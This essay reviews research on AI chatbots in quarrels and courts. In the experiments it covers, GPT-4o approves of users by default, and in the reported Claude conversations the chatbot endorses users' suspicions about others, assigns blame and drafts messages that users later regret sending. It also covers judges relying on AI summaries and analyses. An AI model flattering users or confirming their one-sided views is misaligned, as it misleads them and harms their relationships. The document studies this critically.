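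| The fact that matters most | He tried to control who found out | His sister-in-law had just had a miscarriage and was the host |
| Who is at fault | Nobody, because emotions are unpredictable | The narrator, who was inconsiderate |
| What follows | He shouldn't feel guilty | He should have waited and told his parents in private |

The two replies frame the dispute differently, though both are based on the same account of events and mention the sister-in-law's loss. The approving reply uses her loss to explain why she was upset, while the blaming reply gives it as the reason the narrator should have kept quiet.

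Both replies also get the story wrong. The approving reply praises the narrator for considering his sister-in-law's loss in how he handled the news, but in the story he asked for silence because the couple didn't want people to know yet. The blaming reply suggests that such insensitivity may be why she isn't close to his family, but in the story it is her own family she isn't close to. A participant could have caught either mistake by rereading one paragraph.

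### What the replies changed

The first experiment had 804 participants and also varied whether the replies were warm and chatty or neutral in tone. The second had 801 participants, some of whom were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although GPT-4o had produced all the replies.

In the third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The quarrel had to resemble one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models approved of the user's behaviour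 about as often as the approving chatbot did.

Participants then rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by averaging three ratings on the same scale: whether participants should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The means below are approximate, calculated from the reported differences, percentages and regression results.

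| | Blaming reply | Approving reply | Difference in points | Difference as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the right** | | | | |
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 3.3 | 5.3 | +2.04 | +62% |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 3.6 | 5.1 | +1.53 | +43% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 4.1 | 5.1 | +1.04 | +25% |
| **Willing to repair** | | | | |
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 5.2 | 3.8 | −1.45 | −28% |
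| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 4.9 | 3.9 | −1.03 | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 4.7 | 4.2 | −0.49 | −10% |

The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the 25 per cent in the live chat would have become about 34 per cent. A difference of 1.04 points is about 17 per cent of the scale's full range. In the first experiment the difference was 34 per cent of the range, which is a lot for a single short reply.

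In the live chat, people with the blaming chatbot averaged near the middle of the scale, and those with the approving one averaged about a point closer to "right". Willingness to repair differed by only half a point and stayed above the midpoint in both groups, so the approving chatbot did not turn most people against making peace.

The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels than for imagined ones. This makes sense, because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and may have settled on a view of them long ago. A participant who had learned of the Christmas quarrel two minutes earlier had little to go on except the chatbot's reply. The manager falls in between, because she knows Anna and Ben but hasn't read the emails.

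Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a blaming reply and 50 per cent did so after an approving one. Writing a message is only slightly closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, because the instructions in the first experiment asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the message partly repeated their verdict. Nobody followed up the participants in the live chat to see whether they reconciled with the other person.

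### How much of the difference is flattery

The 1.04 points are the difference between people whom a chatbot had approved of and people whom it had blamed. Nobody rated their behaviour before seeing a reply, and no group got a neutral reply or none at all, so the experiments don't show that sycophantic AI made people a quarter more convinced that they were right.

The effect could come mostly from approval or mostly from blame, depending on how people who had talked to no chatbot would have rated themselves. If their average rating had been 4.9, approval would have added only 0.2 points and blame would have taken away 0.8. If it had been 4.3, most of the effect would have come from approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. A group that waited, or talked to the chatbot about something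 else, would have avoided that problem.

The rating of being right also mixes blame with certainty, so someone who moves from 4 to 5 may have changed their mind about who was to blame or just become more certain.

In the imagined quarrels, the chatbot's approval moved people away from the Reddit readers' verdict. Nobody independently judged the real quarrels discussed in the live chat, and the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous ones in which either person could be right. Some participants had probably behaved well, and the chatbot was right to approve of them. The live chat can therefore show how far a framing moves people, but not how often it misleads them.

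A chatbot also gets only one side of a quarrel, while in court the opposing party can file its own account. If a user leaves out the insult that started the argument, even a fair-minded adviser might approve of the user's behavior. That doesn't justify the models' answers to the Reddit posts, since the human readers had the same one-sided accounts and still blamed the writers.

### Whether people noticed

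Most participants gave no sign of noticing the bias. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written comments for descriptions of the AI as objective, fair or neutral, and found them in 7 per cent of comments about the approving AI and 8 per cent of those about the blaming AI. This is weak evidence, because the other comments didn't mention objectivity, and some participants may have noticed the flattery without mentioning it.

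People also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chat, they rated its competence 0.43 points higher and its integrity 0.45 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7, so they probably didn't think it was just telling them what they wanted to hear.

Cheng and colleagues' second experiment tested whether suspicion of AI makes people less influenced by an approving reply. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI system trusted it less and thought it was lower in quality than those who thought a person had written it. But labelling the reply as AI-written made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to apologise, and it did not reduce the effect of an approving reply.

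Knowing that advice came from AI did not protect people, but noticing sycophancy might still do so. Participants in the live chat had given all their ratings before they learned that the researchers had fixed the chatbot's stance. To test whether noticing helps, the researchers would have had to tell some participants in advance that the chatbot tended to agree with its users.

Doubting an adviser's objectivity might make people less susceptible to its approval. In the second experiment, the approving reply had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective, by 0.72 points for feeling in the right and 0.52 for willingness to repair. But people may have doubted the adviser's objectivity because they disagreed with its reply, in which case their resistance caused the doubt rather than the reverse.

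### No deadline and no distress

None of the three experiments deliberately varied stress, cognitive load or time pressure. The researchers did check whether the effect of sycophancy depended on other characteristics, including age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it. The characteristic closest to stress was neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, and it did not reliably change the effect. But neuroticism describes how someone usually is, and a usually calm person can be very upset after a quarrel.

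The live chat was probably calmer than most real conversations about quarrels. Participants recalled a past conflict, whereas someone might open a chatbot ten minutes after a shouting match. The researchers also chose fairly low-stakes kinds of conflict to avoid causing distress.

The experiments show that fairly calm people with enough time adopt some of an AI system's framing of a dispute. We don't know whether upset or hurried people adopt more of it. Gilbert and colleagues' distracted readers seemed to believe more of the statements they had been told were false, but the attempts to repeat that result were not encouraging.

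There is also reason to expect that a deadline would make little difference when the chatbot flatters the user. In the experiments by Cao, Gomez and Huang, hurried people tended to keep whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, so a hurried user would keep the same verdict in either case. Hurry could matter more when the chatbot disagrees, because a person needs time to take in an unwelcome account and compare it with what they remember. If so, time pressure would be harmful mainly because it makes good criticism less effective. An experiment could test this by adding a deadline to both flattering and critical replies.

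### Distress in real conversations with Claude

People in real distress turn to chatbots, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of what happens when they do. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they did not read the conversations themselves. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest.

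The ratings covered three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life, which the researchers call disempowerment. The chatbot might encourage false beliefs, for example by confirming a user's suspicion of a plot. Users might also let it make value judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person, or take actions for them, such as writing a message to end a relationship. The model rated each of these, along with users' vulnerability, from none to severe. Two of the four scales are shown below in shortened form.

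| Rating | Value judgements | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users work out their own values | The user is stable and has enough support |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion | Some stress, but the user is coping |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | Acute distress, a major upheaval or impaired decision-making |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | A crisis or an immediate danger |

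These ratings measure potential harm, so a conversation could get a moderate rating for value judgements even if Claude's verdict was sensible and the user had already reached it alone.

Severe ratings were rare. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for the other two were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

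Averages over all conversations hide large differences between topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Conversations about quarrels therefore fall in one of the riskier groups, though most conversations in that group had no such rating.

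### What the worrying conversations looked like

The model also summarised groups of similar conversations, and many of the summaries describe quarrels. In one group, Claude acted as a moral judge in workplace conflicts, legal disputes and other matters. It described people as "gaslighting" or "abusive", predicted their motives and assigned percentages of blame. Users asked whether they were wrong or who was right, accepted the answer, and used it to justify more aggressive action against neighbours, relatives and others.

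Chatbots already assign percentages of blame, as participants in the proposed experiment would when dividing 100 points of blame between Anna and Ben. These percentages look precise, but the chatbot usually has only one person's account to base them on.

When Claude encouraged questionable beliefs, it most often endorsed what the user already believed and seldom invented facts. These beliefs were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. No email will show that Ben sent the figures late out of contempt for Anna, but if an AI system confidently says he did, the manager might treat that as another fact about the case. Users rarely disputed the chatbot's moral judgments.

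Some conversations contained evidence of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting that they had followed Claude's advice. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring complaint.

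The researchers found no case in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But they could identify one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and a person who accepts that a colleague is "toxic" seldom comes back to report that this was the chatbot's opinion. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that this harm doesn't occur, and framing a situation as a dispute might cause it.

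### Why the rates might rise with vulnerability

Conversations more often received a moderate or severe rating for beliefs, value judgements or actions when users seemed more vulnerable. Among these conversations, signs of actual harm also became more common as vulnerability rose. This would be expected if distressed people deliberate less and rely more on the chatbot.

The pattern is only a correlation, though, and another possible explanation is that vulnerable people talk about different things. Suppose 8 per cent of conversations about relationships are worrying and 0.5 per cent of all others are, however distressed the user is. If 80 per cent of vulnerable users' conversations concern relationships, 6.5 per cent of their conversations will be worrying. If 10 per cent of other users' conversations do, 1.25 per cent of theirs will be worrying. Vulnerable users would then have a rate about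 five times as high, even though distress had no effect. These shares are invented, but the difference between topics in the real data is about this large.

The link may also come partly from the ratings, because the same model judged both vulnerability and potential harm from the same text. If a user believes that his neighbours are spying on him and Claude encourages this belief, he will tend to score highly on both. Long conversations also give the model more chances to find signs of each. The influence could also run the other way, since a chatbot that confirms someone's fears could make that person more distressed.

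It is also unclear how accurate the ratings were. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of them came within one level of a human rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation as mild would pass whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that belonged in the analysis.

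Vulnerability in this study includes bereavement, isolation, debt and abuse, which can last for years, so it isn't the same as acute stress. The researchers didn't measure time pressure or cognitive load. The manager at the end of her ten-hour day would probably count as mildly vulnerable at most. The data come from one company's chatbot in a single week, and about 60 per cent of the conversations were with one model. The researchers expect quite different rates for other chatbots.

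With those reservations, the study's findings on user ratings fit the experiments. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm, much as participants in the *Science* experiments preferred the chatbot that approved of them. The exceptions were conversations in which users showed signs of having acted against their values. Users gave these a thumbs-up less often than average, presumably because they had come to regret what they did.

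### Deferring to a companion

An emotional bond with a chatbot can give its opinion extra weight. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer AI companions that people treat as friends or partners. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of these two apps, leaving out conversations that were only role-play.

The researchers looked for what they call emotional overreliance, meaning emotional dependence that becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens a person's independence. This is different from following wrong advice. One form is emotional deference, in which people let the companion settle important judgements for them. At least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, and visible harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5 per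 cent (12 conversations).

The first figure depends heavily on how long the conversations were. Only 9.8 per cent of users' messages contained any such behaviour, but if each message had a 2 per cent chance of containing it, a conversation with 50 user messages would have a 64 per cent chance of containing it at least once. The figure also can't be compared directly with the rates for Claude, because the companion users had sought out an emotional relationship and volunteered their conversations.

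Nguyen and colleagues found that no single behaviour reliably signalled harm. Each behaviour's importance depended on accompanying factors such as distress, deference and having few other people to turn to. This suggests that a person who is upset about a quarrel is at more risk if they talk only to the chatbot, but the inference is tentative because it rests on just 12 harmful conversations.

### The chatbot as a neutral third party

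Many people go to a chatbot because they want impartial advice. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle difficulties with other people. Most participants said friends and family tend to support them unconditionally, and that AI was a more neutral and rational third party. One woman said her female friends would "almost always take your side" and decide that the man was no good.

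She may be right about her friends, and this is a fair objection to the comparison with strangers on Reddit, since a chatbot might be no more biased than a loyal friend. But people know that their friends are loyal and can allow for it. A user who thinks a chatbot is neutral has no reason to discount its approval. In the experiment with human and AI labels, approval had the most effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

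Many participants also said they turned to AI only after running out of other ways to solve the problem. People at that point are probably more upset than the participants who recalled an old quarrel for a paid survey, and they may be less likely to ask anyone else afterwards.

### When the chatbot calms people or tells them they were wrong

A chatbot can also improve how people handle a quarrel. Wan and Hwang's participants said AI made them less angry, prompted them to reflect on their own behaviour and kept arguments from getting worse. If strong emotion makes people deliberate less, someone who calms down before replying to a partner may make a better decision, even if the chatbot's advice is ordinary.

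These were people's own accounts, which the others in the quarrels might have disputed, and the researchers had recruited people who already used AI in this way. Users may also feel calmer without having thought more carefully. A chatbot may calm them by helping them see the other person's reasons, or by assuring them that there were none to consider. In the live chats studied by Cheng and colleagues, the approving chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, much less often than the blaming one. Being reassured might feel as good as understanding the other person, but it would leave the user less willing to apologise.

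AI can also push people towards making peace. People who talked to the blaming chatbot felt less sure that they were in the right, and were more willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the approving one. That is a good result for someone who had behaved badly.

But the blaming chatbot was no fairer, because it was instructed to treat users as wrong whatever they described. It would have criticised even someone whose partner had treated them badly, and that person might have ended up apologising for complaining. People in distress or in an abusive relationship could be especially at risk. A useful adviser would ask what the other person would say, then approve or criticise depending on the answer.

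People may be more willing to accept criticism from a chatbot than discussions of sycophancy suggest. Participants in the live chat preferred the approving chatbot, but they didn't reject the blaming one, which spent eight rounds telling them they were in the wrong. They rated the quality of the blaming chatbot's replies at about 5.3 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the approving one, and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions at about 4.8, compared with 5.4. However, they were paid to finish the conversation, whereas an angry user at home can close the window or reword the question until they get an answer they like.

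## Judges with heavy caseloads and an AI assistant

Judges may not have time to read much of what the two sides submit. Court attorneys in Los Angeles who check debt cases spend about four minutes on each, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The files average about 55 pages, so reading one in full in that time would leave less than five seconds per page. This information overload helps explain why courts want AI to do some of the reading.

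### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 of the country's trial courts. In a survey beforehand, the median judge had 366 cases pending and had decided 80 in the previous month.

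JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, a search engine finds ten relevant passages in a collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and the model uses them to write its answer. The judge can open footnotes to read the passages. This design should make invented citations less common, but the model can still misread a passage, and the search can miss an important one.

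The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups.

| | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Each course had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources.

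Judges with the targeted training used the tool much more than those with the general training. Forty weeks after getting access, they had logged in nearly 60 times on average and entered more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for the general training group.

In a later survey, 55 per cent of the control group said they used generative AI for judicial work at least once or twice a week, and targeted training raised this figure by 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever other tools judges had found for themselves, rather than with no AI.

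### More cases resolved

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT and the targeted training helped courts resolve more cases. In a district where 20 per cent of judges had received both in March 2024, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases that year, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's total.

This estimate comes from comparing districts that had a large share of judges in the first trained group with districts that had a small share or none. The researchers did not compare the three groups, because the court statistics cover whole districts and end in 2024, and the general-training and control groups did not start until February 2025.

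The first group was chosen at random from the volunteers, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. Districts with many volunteers may have had energetic leaders who were already pushing to clear the backlog. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between districts and for numbers of judges and vacancies, and found little sign that the districts were already diverging before 2024. But a reform that began in 2024 in the districts with more volunteers could still explain part of the gain. Comparing districts with the same share of volunteers would help, because any differences in how many were in the first group would be due to chance.

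The size of the effect is also surprising. If 20 per cent of the judges produced the whole 6.3 per cent increase, each of them must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases. Yet they entered only about one prompt for every five or six cases. One good draft might serve as a model for many similar rulings, but a 30 per cent increase is a lot to expect from such light use. The paper's summary statistics also seem to contain a mistake, because they list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, and a share can't exceed 1. The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the 6.3 per cent increase, which is uncertain.

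### Caseload, copied text and wrong answers

The researchers asked judges about their caseloads but did not vary those caseloads. In the main analyses they used the answers only to adjust for differences between judges, so the results don't show whether busier judges relied on JudgeGPT more. Judges who had the tool did not report a lighter workload or shorter hours afterwards.

The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, one measure of decision quality, did not rise, and may have fallen by less than 1 per cent in a district with 20 per cent of its judges trained. This is mildly reassuring, but these were appeals within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. People also appeal only if they can afford to and think they might win, so a bad decision may never lead to an appeal.

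The researchers also collected about 4,000 written judgments from participating judges. A detection program classified about 15 per cent of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated. The estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT after the targeted training, but a more cautious statistical test could not rule out a true difference of zero.

This measure estimates who wrote the words, not who made the decision. A judge who reaches her own verdict and has JudgeGPT polish the prose may score high, while one who asks JudgeGPT who should win and then writes up its answer in his own words may score zero.

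The researchers had a GPT model compare the quality of pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the experiment and one from after it. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59 per cent of pairs from judges who had the tool and targeted training, compared with 42 per cent in the control group, though this difference was also statistically uncertain. Its choices matched the ratings of two Pakistani lawyers about 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But a clear, well-argued judgment can still omit the document that should have decided the case, and someone who reads only the judgment cannot detect the omission.

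None of these outcomes measures whether judges accepted wrong answers from JudgeGPT. The number of cases resolved, the appeal rate and the style of the judgments could all look good even if judges sometimes copied a false statement of the law. The researchers have the chat logs and many of the judgments, so they could look for mistakes in JudgeGPT's answers and check how many reappear in those judgments.

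Judges asked for information about law or procedure in nearly 60 per cent of the logged prompts. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to produce something close to the decision itself, such as the outcome, the reasoning or a full draft, and gave it little guidance. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business in a few sentences and asked, "what should be the fate of case?", so the answer could take into account only the facts that the judge had chosen to include.

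Targeted training led judges to use the assistant more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open questions about the law, whose answers are harder to check. But summaries and questions about pasted documents still made up only about 4 per cent of the average judge's conversations. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how an AI summary affects a judge who reads it before the file.

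### Two accurate summaries of a late kitchen

An AI summary can shape how a judge sees a dispute even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a café owner hires a builder to fit a kitchen by 1 May. Under the contract, the builder owes £200 for each day he is late, and any change to the deadline needs both signatures. On 10 April, the owner texts him to ask for a larger oven. The builder replies that this will take longer, and she tells him to go ahead. He finishes on 22 May, 21 days late. She deducts £4,200 from his bill, and he sues for the money.

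One summary might read:

> The builder agreed to finish the kitchen by 1 May and to pay £200 for each day of delay. The contract allowed changes to the deadline only with both parties' signatures, and they signed none. He finished on 22 May. The issue is whether he can avoid a charge that he accepted in writing.

Another might read:

> Three weeks before the kitchen was due, the owner asked for a larger oven. The builder warned her that this would take longer, and she told him to go ahead. He finished on 22 May, and she deducted £4,200 for lateness. The issue is whether she can charge him for a delay that followed her own request.

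The choice of issue affects which law the judge looks up. After the first summary, she will probably look for cases on whether courts enforce clauses that require contract changes to be signed. After the second, she is more likely to look for cases about people who agree to something informally and later insist on the written terms. Both lines of cases are relevant, but a judge with ten minutes may read only one.

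The order of the facts suggests a cause. The first summary opens with a promise, so finishing on 22 May looks like a breach of it. The second opens with the owner's request, so the same date looks like the result of her changing her mind.

The judge will find it harder to notice what each summary leaves out. The first omits the text messages, and the second the clause about signatures. If she checks the first summary against the file, she will confirm the deadline, the daily charge and that there is no signed change. Because every sentence matches the file, she may reasonably conclude that the summary is reliable and stop reading before she gets to the messages. Footnotes would not prevent this, because they only help a reader check what is in a summary.

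Giving the judge both summaries would help, but might not be enough. Suppose the builder's diary shows that he worked on another job for ten days in April. The oven may then account for only 11 of the 21 days, and it might be fair to let the owner keep £2,000. Neither summary mentions the diary, and a judge who treats the case as a choice between the two may never look for it.

Some evidence suggests that judges are susceptible to this kind of framing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites experiments in which professional judges showed framing effects and were influenced by irrelevant numbers. Judges also seem to use fewer facts than they think they do. In American trademark cases, courts say they apply tests with as many as thirteen factors, but two factors appear to decide most cases. In one experiment on bail, a rule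 with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If two facts usually settle a case, which two the summary puts first could greatly affect the decision.

None of these studies tested AI summaries. Researchers could adapt the proposed experiment with two summaries of Anna and Ben's quarrel for judges by using the kitchen dispute instead. Recording whether the judges open the text messages would show whether a deadline stops them from finding what the summary left out.

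### Checking debt cases with cited evidence

Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgment in debt cases. When the person sued does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a contested hearing. Court staff must first check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The assistant recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied and quotes the evidence from the file, rather than writing a free-form summary.

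The checks are important because few people defend themselves. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. The researchers audited 188 default judgments and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after an 80-minute training session. About half had the assistant, and everyone had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent without it. They also took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

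Most of the improvement seems to have come from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims. One requirement was that the creditor prove the date of the last payment and sue within the time limit. The reported rates imply that, among 204 reviews, students without the assistant wrongly rejected about 42 valid claims on this point and missed 3 defective ones. With the assistant, they wrongly rejected about 23 and missed 1.

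Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But when its recommendation was wrong, students who saw it tended to do slightly worse than students who reviewed the same cases without it. This is some evidence of overreliance, although the useful recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

The result may not apply to court staff with four minutes per case. Both groups of students had the same ten-minute limit, so the experiment doesn't show what less time would do. The students were also inclined to reject claims, whereas the court had approved all 92 cases in one sample, including 6 with serious defects. For someone who approves nearly everything, the AI's most dangerous mistake is a wrong "satisfied", because it confirms what they were about to do.

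The assistant also had little opportunity to frame the dispute, because lawyers and judges had fixed the list of requirements before it read any case. It could get the date of the last payment wrong, but it could not treat the case as being about something else. A fixed list is a good safeguard when every case raises the same questions. Such a list would be harder to write for the café owner and the builder, because the judge also has to work out which questions their case raises.

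Another experiment suggests that summaries may not even save time. In a 2024 study by Nielsen and colleagues, described by Worledge and colleagues, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI-written summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Like a summary, highlighting directs attention to some facts over others, but readers can still see the unmarked sentences.

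### Risk scores that judges often overrule

Judges have used risk scores for much longer. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and most come from simple statistical formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and find no sign that judges over-rely on them.

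The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, though they would often have made the same decision without it. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. In a laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

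A judge who overrules a score has not necessarily thought carefully either. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

These findings suggest that judges don't simply obey computers, but they don't establish how judges respond under a heavy caseload. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say workload influences how people respond to automated advice, but they cite general research on automation bias, including the 2012 review behind the 26 per cent figure, rather than experiments with judges.

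A summary could also affect judges more than a score does. A judge who disagrees with a score can decide from what she knows about the defendant. If she has read only a summary, most of what she knows about the case comes from the AI system, so she has much less information with which to question it.

### Human review that only has to look fair

Courts often answer worries about AI by promising that a human will make the final decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied how this promise affects public opinion. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

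People see decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer reduced this gap, even when the reviewer did very little checking. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

Perceived fairness is therefore a poor measure of deliberation. Suppose one judge spends half an hour comparing a recommendation with the file, and another signs it after ten seconds. If the public considers both procedures equally fair, we can't tell from its ratings which judge checked the recommendation. Perhaps people mainly want a human to be responsible for the decision, which is reasonable, but a judge can be responsible without having read the file.

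Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. Overloaded courts are particularly at risk because they lack time for careful review, and the public appears to approve just as much when judges sign off quickly. To find out whether judges actually review recommendations, a court would have to insert known mistakes and count how many the judges catch, or at least record which documents they open.

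### AI judges and the better advocate

An AI system that analyses a case may also favour whichever side argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 legal questions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Appeal judges had disagreed about all of them, so none had an uncontroversial right answer.

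Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of every question. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different models, and named the winner. The researchers tested 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different settings.

Because each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, it should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference. The researchers measured how far the results departed from this:

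persuadability = |wins by advocate 1 − wins by advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Scores can range from 0 to 0.5.

Every AI judge could be persuaded to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63 to just over 90 per cent of the time.

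A low score isn't necessarily good. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who can't tell strong arguments from weak ones, and effectively picks at random, would also appear hard to persuade. Courts hear arguments so that good ones can change the result, so a high score isn't always bad either. The worry is that, on the same facts and law, the winner may depend on who can afford the better advocate.

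No human judges took part, so the experiment doesn't show that AI judges are easier to persuade than people, or that hurried judges are easier to persuade than unhurried ones. Clients pay more for good barristers because they expect human judges to respond to skill too. The researchers chose close cases, and advocacy should matter much less when the law is clear.

The results are more relevant to a human judge who relies on an AI system's analysis of the arguments. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle argues, in response to the British government's plan to give Crown Court judges AI assistants, that a model doing research and case analysis shapes the judge's decision even if it doesn't make it. He considers this a concern when judges are short of time. The inference is sensible, but his experiment did not test it.

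Time pressure could increase the advantage of having a better lawyer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the two sides have equally good cases, and the AI analysis favours the better-represented side 70 per cent of the time. A judge adopts the analysis in 40 cases out of 100 and decides the rest without being influenced by the lawyers' skill. The better-represented side then wins 28 + 30 = 58 cases. If a growing backlog leads her to adopt the analysis in 80 cases, that side wins 56 + 10 = 66, eight more than before, although she is no easier to persuade. But if the better lawyer would have influenced her just as much when she read the arguments herself, using the AI analysis would make no difference.

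Courts have a safeguard that the manager dealing with Anna and Ben lacks. Suttle and Lillis cite the long-standing principle that each party should be able to respond to the material a judge uses to decide a case. If that principle covers AI summaries, both sides should see the summary before the judge does and be able to correct it. The builder's lawyer would quickly notice that the text messages were missing, and the owner's lawyer would have good reason to bring up the diary.
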